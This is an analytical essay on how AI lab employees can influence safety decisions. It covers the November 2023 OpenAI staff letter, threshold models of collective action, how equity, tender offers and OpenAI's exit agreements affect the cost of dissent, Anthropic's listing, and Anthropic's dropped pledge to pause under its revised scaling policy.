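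The last explanation is social pressure, which would have led some people to sign despite privately disagreeing. Wccftech reported that some employees did feel pressed to sign. Senior executives had signed early, so holding out meant publicly disagreeing with one's own boss. If Altman returned, he would also be able to work out which 23 people had not signed.

The number of signatures rose from 500 to more than 700 within hours, but this is limited evidence of pressure, because people who had each decided alone would also have signed quickly once the letter reached them. It is also unclear how spontaneous the letter was. Murati testified that employees pushed for Altman's return on their own, but Shontell had heard that a venture capital firm helped to draft the letter, and Altman's text to Murati suggests that he knew about it and had some say in its timing.

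### How fifty signatures can become 750

Several of these motives could have moved different employees on the same afternoon. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a simple model of such situations. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. A fervent supporter of Altman might have a threshold of zero. A nervous employee might wait for 500 names, because a board can't punish that many people.

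Here is an invented company of 770 people.

| Number of people | Each signs once this many have signed | Total signatures afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 200 | 500 | 700 |
| 50 | 700 | 750 |
| 20 | never | 750 |

Let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. When x people have signed, F(x) people are willing to sign, so the number of signatures keeps rising until F(x) = x. In this company, F(0) = 50, F(50) = 200, and so on up to F(750) = 750, where the number stops rising.

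Now suppose that ten of the first fifty become a little more cautious and wait until they see fifty names. Forty people sign, and nobody else does because the next group is also waiting for fifty. The letter ends with 40 signatures instead of 750, even though 760 of the 770 employees feel exactly as they did before.

In the first version of the example, only 50 people would have signed on their own. Likewise, the 747 people who signed at OpenAI could have included anywhere from a few dozen convinced supporters to several hundred. The published counts do not narrow this range, because the first was already above 500, and the early signatures determine whether a letter spreads.

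Under this model, it is also hard to say what share of the signatures was due to money. If the pending share sale had been the only thing that persuaded those ten cautious people to sign at once, it would have directly influenced only ten employees, but the letter would have failed without it. The same could be true of Murati's signature at the top of the list, or of Microsoft's offer, which lowered the risk of signing for everyone at the same time. Loyalty could have motivated the first signers, fear for the company and its shares later ones, and social pressure the last.

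Thresholds for resigning would have been higher than for signing, because changing employers is a much bigger step than adding a name to a list. This is another reason to doubt that 747 people would have gone to Microsoft, and to think that the number who did would have depended heavily on who went first.

### Was it a vote against safety?

People close to the dismissal still disagree about how far it concerned safety. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the release of GPT-4 in India was one of the incidents that worried them. Courthouse News reported Campbell's testimony that this launch went ahead without initial approval by safety reviewers or the board. The directors' choice of Shear also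 suggests that safety concerned them, since his past warnings about AI had helped to win them over.

Other evidence points to a quarrel over management and honesty. According to the courtroom updates by Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Toner said the cause was a "pattern of behavior" involving "honesty and candor", rather than any single act. Murati said her own concerns were "completely management related". Sutskever's document did include Murati's account of Altman misleading her about the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he knew of this only secondhand and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

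The two readings overlap. Outside directors get most of their information from the chief executive, so if they cannot trust him, they cannot judge whether the company's models are safe. The board could therefore have had a safety reason to remove Altman even if no particular model was too dangerous to release. But this argument is subtler than an objection to a dangerous product, and the directors never presented it to the staff.

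Most employees knew little about why the board had fired Altman beyond one sentence about candour and a Sunday statement that his "lack of transparency" had undermined the board's supervision. Murati was best placed to tell them more, but Toner complained in her testimony that Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her own conversations with the directors had contributed to their decision. Hundreds of people may have signed the letter beneath Murati's name without knowing that she had helped to build the case against Altman. Because nobody had given them a safety argument for firing him, they cannot have been voting against one when they signed.

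A critic could reply that the signers showed how little they valued the board as a safeguard, since they knew it existed to restrain the company and demanded that all its members resign before hearing their reasons. This criticism has some merit, because most of the staff evidently cared more about keeping OpenAI together than about keeping its directors independent. Some, like Campbell, thought that keeping the company together was also necessary for safety, but it is impossible to tell from the letter alone how many agreed with her.

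### What kind of power the staff had

The directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last a week. The staff had real power because they acted together and the company could not have replaced them. Their success does not show that the same 747 people could have stopped Altman from releasing a model.

In November 2023 almost everyone with money or authority wanted what the staff wanted. The chief technology officer signed first, the investors were pressing for Altman's return, and Microsoft had guaranteed everybody a job. Meeting the staff's demands cost OpenAI no revenue and rescued the share sale. The staff added to the commercial pressure on the board rather than checking it. Employees who demanded that a profitable model be held back would instead be opposing their own managers. Investors would probably support the managers, and a long delay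 could lower the price of the employees' own shares.

The letter's success also set back employees who had signed it out of concern for safety. Nadella said he had suggested "mostly general business leaders" for the new board because he "didn't think the challenge was safety", Luciano-Adams reported. Campbell testified that she worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the people they replaced. She left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI dissolved her team. The following April, she and 11 other former employees, most of them from safety and policy jobs, asked the court to hear them in Musk's lawsuit, according to Fortune (2025).

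## How shares and tender offers change what dissent costs

The share sale that the November 2023 crisis put at risk went ahead in early 2024, after Altman returned. OpenAI and Anthropic have since let staff sell billions of dollars' worth of shares, and Anthropic has listed on the stock market. This wealth gives employees something to lose if they object or resign, but it can also mean they no longer need the job.

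### What the employees own

OpenAI used to pay its staff in profit participation units instead of ordinary shares. Each unit entitled its holder to part of any future profits. Outside investors had a similar claim. In April 2023 they put $300 million into a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that this bought them no control, only a place in a profit-sharing "waterfall", in which a company pays groups of holders one after another in a fixed order. OpenAI had no profits to share, so in practice a unit was worth whatever an investor would pay for it at the next sale. OpenAI replaced the units with ordinary stock when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

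Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed in advance, and partly in restricted stock units, which are promised shares that must first vest. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports, citing the company's prospectus, that the options outstanding on 30 June 2026 were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. Vested options accounted for $50.1 billion of this, and holders had yet to earn the remaining $48.1 billion or so.

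The unvested options would come to about $9 million per person if divided equally among Anthropic's 5,300 employees. The prospectus does not break the total down by employee, but the distribution is probably very uneven, because Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and the people who joined early got their options at much lower prices than later recruits.

### Selling shares in an unlisted company

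*OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) lists recent share sales by OpenAI staff, and The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes Anthropic's 2025 tender offer. The April 2026 figures come from Anthropic's prospectus.

| Sale | Valuation or price | Total | Limit for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $157 billion | $1.5 billion | not given |
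| Anthropic, 2025 | $61.5 billion | several hundred million dollars | 20% of their shares, up to $2 million |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | not given |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $25.91 a share | $4.66 billion | not given |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | about $7 billion | not given |

Anthropic's 2025 tender offer was open to current and former employees with at least two years at the company. Someone with $4 million in shares could sell $800,000 worth, and someone with $50 million could sell only $2 million worth. Many of these people therefore held valuable shares long before they had much of that value in cash.

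Selling early has also been expensive. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it priced its shares at $83, 3.2 times the price in April's tender offer. Shares that an employee sold for $1 million in April would have been worth $3.2 million at the listing price. People who expect such growth may keep their shares, so their wealth still depends on the company's success.

Labs use these sales partly to keep their staff. reporter.gr's *OpenAI* described the October 2025 sale as a way to keep researchers whom Meta and other rivals were trying to hire. Employees who can raise cash without resigning have one less reason to leave. Thrive Capital, SoftBank and other investors bought the shares in that sale, but in August 2026 OpenAI bought employees' shares with its own money. Its leaders then decided when staff could sell and also paid for the shares, which makes it uncomfortable for an employee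 to criticise them.

### Objecting and leaving have different prices

A hypothetical employee has $5 million in vested shares and $3 million in unvested ones. She wants her lab to delay its next model, which would cut the company's valuation by 10%. If the lab agrees, she loses 10% of $8 million, or $800,000. If she resigns, she keeps her vested shares but forfeits the unvested $3 million.

Her vested shares are worth V, her unvested shares are worth U, and the delay lowers the valuation by a fraction d. Winning the delay costs her d × (V + U), and resigning costs her U. The table shows how the two costs change as her shares vest and she sells them, assuming the share price otherwise stays the same and she gets no new grants.

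| Her position | Vested shares | Unvested shares | Cost of the delay | Cost of resigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $5 million | $3 million | $0.8 million | $3 million |
| After selling $4 million of vested shares | $1 million | $3 million | $0.4 million | $3 million |
| After everything vests, with nothing sold | $8 million | none | $0.8 million | nothing |
| After everything vests and she sells it all | none | none | nothing | nothing |

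An employee who sells shares has less money at risk if she objects, whereas vesting reduces what she would forfeit by leaving. A tender offer may therefore encourage employees to object more than it encourages them to leave. The company can also award her new shares each year, so that she always has unvested shares to lose if she leaves.

The $0.8 million overstates how much the share price should deter her, because one employee rarely decides whether a model ships. If her objection raises the chance of a delay by one percentage point, it costs her an expected $8,000. On these numbers, shares deter a lone critic mainly because being fired would cost her the unvested ones as well as her job. Even a 5% chance of losing those shares has an expected cost of $150,000.

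Managers would find it hard to dismiss 400 people, but a group that large is more likely than one employee to win the delay, which would lower the value of its members' shares. If each member held as much stock as she does and the group raised the chance of a delay by 50 percentage points, each would lose an expected $400,000.

Shares can also give her a financial reason to object, since a serious accident could hurt the company more than a delay. Suppose a delay that lowers the valuation by 10% would prevent an accident that would halve it. Considering only her shares, she should prefer the delay if the chance of the accident is above 20%, because a 20% chance of losing half the valuation is an expected loss of 10%. Someone who cared about the people the accident might harm would want the delay at a much lower probability.

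Employees may also disregard a 10% fall in the share price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reported that Anthropic's shares lost 8.5% on their second day of trading. A share price can recover after a delay, but an employee who resigns does not get forfeited shares back.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement containing a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. It threatened to take vested equity, which employees had already earned, from those who refused.

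Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he expected this to cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but an earlier duty of confidentiality still barred him from revealing its secrets.

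Few people outside the company knew about these terms, because the agreement forbade anyone who signed it from mentioning its existence. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, exposed it on 17 May, the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, left OpenAI. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2024), she wrote that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that former employees who broke it could also lose all their vested equity.

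Under these terms, the hypothetical employee would lose $3 million by resigning and signing, but $8 million by resigning and refusing to sign. OpenAI was in effect putting a $5 million price on her right to criticise it. Leaving and then explaining why was therefore her most expensive option.

Sam Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement, including the line "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". The company may well never have taken anyone's equity, but a threat can work without being carried out, and nearly everyone had signed.

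The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked company documents. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the terms. A chief executive can sign a document without reading all of it, so the signature does not prove that Altman lied about not knowing the terms. If he did not know, he approved a threat to his employees' savings without noticing it.

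Besides confiscation of their equity, departing employees risked being shut out of future tender offers, and OpenAI had given them little time to decide. A former employee who kept the equity but could not take part in tender offers might have waited years to get any money for it.

OpenAI soon backed down. It promised not to cancel vested equity and told former employees it was releasing them from non-disparagement clauses that did not also bind the company. Outsiders could not easily check that everyone had received this message, because anyone still bound by the old terms could not safely say so.

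One man's refusal and a journalist's reporting had changed the policy within about a week. This was a success for dissent, but OpenAI could grant it easily because the company was giving up a threat it said it had never carried out, and it did not have to delay a product or forgo revenue. The change still helped later critics, who could leave and speak out without risking their vested shares.

### Stock options and accounting fraud

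There is little systematic evidence on whether shares keep AI researchers quiet, but accounting scholars have studied a similar question at ordinary companies. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, 2016) examines the stock options that US companies accused of misreporting their finances gave to employees below the top executives. It compares options granted during the alleged misreporting with those granted by similar companies and by the same companies in years when they were not misreporting.

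Companies granted these employees more options while misreporting and fewer after the misreporting stopped. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were also less likely to face whistleblower allegations. The study concluded that managers may use options to discourage staff from exposing misreporting.

Comparing a company with itself in other years rules out some permanent differences between honest and dishonest companies, but it can't rule out every other explanation. A company that exaggerates its profits often has a rising share price, which makes options attractive to employees for reasons unrelated to silence. The study also covers only misreporting that eventually came to light. If options sometimes kept a fraud from being discovered, that company would be missing from the sample and the true effect could be larger.

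Options can also be more sensitive to bad news than shares. Anthropic's shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November 2026. An employee with an option to buy at $80 would have a paper gain of $7.64, which a 10% fall in the share price would wipe out. But the average exercise price of Anthropic's options in June was only $2.89. At that exercise price, a 10% fall would reduce the gain from $84.75 to $75.99, also about 10%. Options held by Anthropic's early employees therefore behave almost like shares, and these employees have less reason to fear a modest fall than option holders at a typical company.

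A safety warning may also affect the share price less than an accounting disclosure would. Exposing inflated profits will almost certainly lower a price that depends on them, but investors might not believe a warning about a dangerous model, or might expect the company to fix the problem. The study makes it more plausible that equity discourages dissent, but it doesn't provide a good estimate of the size of that effect in an AI lab.

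### Money already in the bank

The opposite argument is that rich employees are harder to intimidate. Suppose two researchers would each forfeit $3 million by resigning. One has $50,000 in savings and would lose 98% of her wealth, while the other has already sold $5 million of shares and would lose 37.5%. The second could live comfortably without working again and is much freer to leave.

Selling shares in a tender offer would strengthen staff in a dispute with their leaders, because a threat to resign is more believable from people who no longer need the money. Someone who keeps working after making several million dollars presumably has other reasons to be there, and more shares may not be enough to keep them.

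A researcher with $5 million can afford to resign in protest, but can also retire, found a start-up or keep working on the most interesting problems in the field. Those who care most about safety may have the strongest reason to stay, if they think their work makes the models safer. A wave of resignations after a tender offer would therefore be hard to interpret unless the people leaving said why.

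Some people have spoken out before they were financially secure. Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his family's wealth, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested. The risk of losing money does not keep everyone quiet, but we can't tell from these cases how many colleagues stayed quiet because of it.

### Shares promised to charity

Canelakes reported that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* repeated TechCrunch's estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which could bring a further $53 billion from the company.

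These pledges are some of the best evidence that many employees care about more than personal wealth. They are weaker evidence that employees care about safety, because donors can choose other causes. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) mentioned global health and animal welfare charities among those hoping for donations. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

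A pledge can also increase an employee's interest in the share price. Suppose someone pledges 10,000 shares worth $83 each and the company adds 30,000, so that the charity would receive $3.32 million. A 10% fall in the price would cost the charity $332,000, four times the loss on the employee's 10,000 shares alone. An employee who wants to fund AI safety research might then hesitate to hurt Anthropic's valuation, even without being greedy. The charities waiting for the money have the same reason to hesitate.

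Pledging shares gives employees a little formal power, because pledged shares come with Class E votes. But IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* described a rule that could eliminate these votes. If the group holding the founders' special share has fewer than three co-founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels both that share and the Class E stock without paying for them.

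The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the listing price. The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody can force the founders to honour them. Even if they do, they will keep shares worth $28 billion at that price, an average of $4 billion each, and so will still have a large personal stake in the company's success.

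Anthropic has also put 5% of its fully diluted shares into a charitable fund that it owns. The board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that this baseline was the $83 listing price. The next addition would become possible at about $124.50 a share, so a higher valuation could also mean more money for charity.

### What a stock-market listing changes

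Lock-up agreements, which bar insiders from selling for a set period, kept Anthropic's employees from selling all their shares as soon as the company listed. Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, while protesters outside called for a freeze on AI.

An eligible employee with 100,000 vested shares could sell 10% of them, or 10,000 shares, worth about $972,000 at that day's closing price of $97.17. The prospectus permits the sale of a further 35% after Anthropic publishes its annual results for 2026. For most holders, the restriction on selling the rest ends at the latest 180 days after the listing, in mid-May 2027. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put the limit at 365 days for the co-founders and anyone with more than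 0.5% of the company.

The lock-ups leave most employees exposed to the share price through the winter. They can see what their shares are worth each day but cannot yet sell most of them. An objection that delayed a model then could lower the price just before they were free to sell. Investors are also watching for those sales. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* calculated from the prospectus that staff and some other shareholders could put about 1.6 billion shares on the market in the first 76 days, and Anthropic warned that such sales could push the price down.

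Once the lock-ups end in the spring, employees should be able to sell all their vested shares and then object without worrying about the share price. They will still forfeit unvested shares if they resign. The rules also cover former employees, who can sell on the open market without needing the company to invite them to a tender offer. This removes much of the power OpenAI once had over critics who had left.

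A stock market listing also affects what employees can do with what they know. US law forbids them to trade on important information that the company has not published, so a researcher who discovers a serious flaw in a model cannot sell her shares and then raise the alarm. But a listed company can face legal action for misleading its investors, and federal law protects employees who report such deception.

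Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, warned investors that the company might make decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of its shares. Shareholders who have read this will find it harder to argue that a safety delay surprised them. The warning makes it easier for leaders to delay a model, but it does not require them to.

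thezvi found the document less reassuring. He thought it played down both the dangers of AI and the costs Anthropic would accept to reduce them. He also read it as saying that the company would lose to its rivals unless it could use AI to improve its own AI. If so, investors have bought shares in a company that expects to need rapid progress.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Employees can quote this promise to him if they think he is rushing a release. But he still decides whether a system is safe enough, and the promise gives them no way to overrule him.

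OpenAI's employees are still waiting for a listing. The company filed confidential papers with the US stock-market regulator in June 2026 but gave no date for listing, and said some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. Sarycheva reported in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд* that the listing might slip to 2027. Because the filing is confidential, outsiders cannot yet see how much equity the staff hold or what lock-up they would face. The August buyback included former employees, but until OpenAI lists, its leaders can decide whether to include them in the next one.

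## Why safety-minded staff may want their company to stay ahead

An employee who fears AI may have a reason besides money to help her company release models quickly. She may believe the world is safer if her company leads. People who say safety-motivated employees check commercial pressure usually assume those employees want restraint. Two researchers who left Anthropic in 2026 described colleagues who wanted to win the race because they understood the dangers of AI.

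One of the two was Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed his resignation post in Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the dangers to heart, while people at Anthropic understood them well but expected nobody else to act responsibly and so thought they had to get there first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had quit two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had none to protect when he wrote this. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, also takes the danger seriously. Fortune (2026) reported that he had cited a risk of catastrophe close to 10%.

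### From fear of AI to faster releases

The case for staying ahead starts from a prediction that other companies will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used this prediction in early 2026 to explain why the company had dropped a pledge to pause. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

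A careful company that stays ahead can study the newest models, which may be dangerous in ways older ones are not. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's claim that it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit" if it fell behind.

A leading company may also influence its rivals and the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic hoped that these safeguards would become voluntary industry standards and later inform legislation.

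Safety research and maintaining the company's influence are expensive, and the money has to come from customers and investors. A model that sells well pays for both. By this reasoning, an employee who cared only about safety could still want the next model to come out on time.

### Where the reasoning may fail

The speed of the race depends partly on what Anthropic does. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined the company in October 2024 and came to lead a research infrastructure team, quit in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), first published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, he argued that Anthropic had significantly accelerated the race. He wrote that it had pushed the frontier forward, that Chinese developers had learned from its models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and that it had put pressure on OpenAI and Google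 to concentrate on AI that can improve itself. If he is right, Anthropic helped create the race it cites as its reason for keeping up. But he did not estimate how much slower the race would have been without Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google had plenty of reasons to compete with each other.

The claim that safety research needs frontier models is also debatable. Researchers can study many problems on existing models, and a company that stopped training new ones could ask its rivals for access to theirs. But the rivals might refuse, or grant access only if embarrassing results stayed private.

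Anthropic has better evidence that it can influence others. It published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks. But OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of Anthropic's models in 2023, so Anthropic set this example without being in the lead.

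Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that government action on AI safety had been slow and that the issue had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. Williams and Freund replied that if companies cannot slow down alone, then by its own logic Anthropic must push harder for regulation. A supporter of staying ahead could answer that the leading company is the most credible advocate of a slowdown, because nobody can accuse it of asking for one just to catch up.

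If falling behind is bad for safety, any delay that makes Anthropic lose customers is bad for safety too, and employees can use this argument to justify almost any release. Zarkesh wrote that he gradually became disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for decisions that risked Anthropic's position. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to make models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

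He also mentioned zero data retention, under which an AI company does not store a customer's data. Anthropic had decided to drop it but then reversed that decision, and he attributed the reversal to competition. But he gave Anthropic credit for several costly decisions, including delaying its next large training run.

### How dangerous the rivals have to be

Suppose r is the chance of a catastrophe if a careful lab leads and s is the chance if a rival leads. By racing, the careful lab raises its chance of leading by q. But racing also leaves everyone less time for safety work, which adds a to the danger whoever leads. Racing reduces the total risk only if

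q × (s − r) > a

In an invented example, the risk is 10% if the careful lab leads (r) and 20% if its rival leads (s). Racing raises the careful lab's chance of leading from 20% to 60%, but the lost time adds 5 percentage points to the risk whichever lab leads. The total risk is 18% if the careful lab holds back and 19% if it races, so it should hold back. If its employees believe s is 30%, the totals become 26% and 23%, and racing looks safer. The decision changes once s exceeds r by more than 12.5 percentage points, and nobody can measure that difference.

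Employees who want to keep racing therefore have a reason to think badly of their rivals. Zarkesh argued that this incentive affects both Anthropic as an institution and its individual employees, and that the company's "dogmatic and hawkish" views of its competitors and China have held back cooperation. The more charitably Anthropic's staff see OpenAI, the harder it is for them to justify their own work on safety grounds.

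He was most worried about how this would affect negotiations over pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity losses, a closely guarded measure of how well a model predicts text, which companies could use to track one another's progress. He called the publication "a true olive branch". He feared that Anthropic would find it hard to trust its rivals or to support a pacing agreement that made it lose its position.

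His example also shows why employees might have good reason for suspicion. He conceded that OpenAI may expect perplexity-based limits to favour it, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. He identified an incentive to distrust OpenAI but gave little evidence that the distrust is mistaken.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic acted on the case for staying ahead on 24 February 2026, when it issued version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable of helping someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards, which it grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If it could not do so in time, it would pause training or delay the model's release.

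This pledge always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The pledge's second version, in 2024, also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then urge the US government to regulate.

Williams and Freund compare the old policy with the new one.

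| Subject | Before | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready in time | Anthropic pauses, unless the exception applies | No pledge to pause |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Required, but Anthropic may lower them if rivals lag behind | Recommended for the whole industry; Anthropic adopts them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
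| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic explains how it has made the risks acceptable | No such commitment |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular schedule | Every three to six months, with a separate list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. This uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. More capable models might also need some safeguards that seemed beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

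These reasons depend on the fear of falling behind. A company that did not mind losing its position could have paused when tests were unclear and safeguards were missing.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had could have forced the company to pause. Someone who wanted Anthropic to slow down could still agree that this was a bad way to get honest test results.

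Williams and Freund disliked the change to Anthropic's policy at first but later accepted most of it. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still concluded that dropping the pledge to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

The change had mixed effects for employees. Those with ordinary clearance can read the risk reports without redactions, and anyone can report a suspected violation of the policy through an anonymous channel. Staff may therefore know more about the danger than before, but if they read that a model is too dangerous, they can no longer point to their leaders' promise to stop.

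### What staff said in public

thezvi quoted several Anthropic employees by name, among them Drake Thomas, Sam Bowman and Hubinger. Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first policy, yet thought the new one substantially better. He had three significant complaints about it. He also admitted that many employees, himself included, had made the old commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and said this deserved criticism.

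Bowman called the changes an attempt to find the commitments with the most leverage now that prospects for regulation and coordination were worse. He wrote that Anthropic had misjudged those prospects, "which is sad". Hubinger had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the change, he said he had meant only that the policy set out clear lines, and that he had never claimed Anthropic would not move them.

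Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, remembered stronger assurances. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to break them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk, argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety. Thomas agreed that the commitments had played some part in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more.

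Statements from a few people who were willing to discuss their employer in public do not show how many of their colleagues approved of the change. Those who disliked it had more reason to keep quiet.

### Why staff might agree with their leaders

An employee may support her leaders because she has thought hard about their arguments and accepts them. She may instead be rationalising a conclusion that suits her, or she may have already agreed when Anthropic hired her. Her behaviour could look the same in all three cases, and she wouldn't object to a fast release in any of them, but the cases differ in whether new evidence could change her mind.

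A safety-minded employee who has thought through why she wants her company to stay ahead should disagree with its leaders on some details and be able to say in advance what would make her want a pause. Thomas fits this description better than most. He could list faults in the new policy, and he had time to think, since by his account staff could follow early discussion of something like it from January 2025. But his admission about the old promises did Anthropic little harm, because the company had already dropped them.

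People find it hard to notice their own motivated reasoning. Zarkesh wrote that he did not appreciate the extent of his until he had left the company. He said that people who think of themselves as altruists are very uncomfortable considering that their work may be harmful, and that working with intelligent colleagues who share a bias makes it harder to see. Owning shares in the company may add to the temptation to rationalise. However, Zarkesh already had doubts when he resigned, and he then had hundreds of conversations with people outside the company, so he may have changed his mind because he learned something new.

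A fairer test would show employees a description of a lab dropping a safety pledge, with Anthropic's name on half the copies and OpenAI's on the rest. Employees might have good reason to trust Anthropic more, but if they excused it and condemned OpenAI for the same decision, they should be able to point to a real difference between the companies.

Hiring could have changed the balance of opinion at Anthropic even if no one changed their mind. The company grew from about 940 employees to about 5,300 in under two years, so at least 82% of its staff arrived during that time. If 500 of the original 940 had wanted Anthropic to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and all of them had stayed and kept that view while every recruit disagreed, they would now make up only about 9% of the staff. Departures could have a similar effect if the people who most wanted a pause were the most likely to leave.

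But hiring people who already agree cannot explain why an employee who joined because of the pledge to pause now approves of dropping it. She must have changed her mind. Researchers could learn how common this is by surveying recruits when they join and every year afterwards, including after they leave. If individual answers stayed the same while the company's average moved, hiring and departures would be the cause. If individual answers changed soon after leaders announced a new position, the cause could be either persuasion or rationalisation.

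A credible agreement among the labs to slow down would help distinguish employees who accepted the case for staying ahead after careful thought from those who were rationalising. That case assumes that rivals will not slow down, so the first group should want Anthropic to join such an agreement, while the second would probably find fault with every proposal. Zarkesh expects perfectly reasonable arguments against almost any pacing scheme, so the two groups might be hard to tell apart during the negotiations. Telling them apart would be easier if employees wrote down beforehand which terms they would accept.

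## Resigning over safety, from 2020 to 2026

Employees who cannot persuade their lab's leaders to slow down can resign. Safety-motivated staff have been doing so since late 2020, some quietly and one publicly, to an audience of more than 100 million people.

### The group that founded Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. Several colleagues left around the same time, and in 2021 the group founded Anthropic. According to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, the founders were worried about OpenAI's safety protocols and argued that their approach was more responsible. Amodei later gave the podcaster Lex Fridman a milder explanation. He said it was unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to pursue your own.

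OpenAI carried on without the group, even though it included people who had built GPT-3, then the company's most advanced language model. OpenAI hired Jan Leike from DeepMind to lead its research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. It kept training larger models and released ChatGPT in November 2022. It might have moved faster if the group had stayed, but it did not adopt their approach to win them back.

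The founders had a much larger effect outside OpenAI, where they created a competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described how he thinks a careful company improves the others. Many recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he claims those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do.

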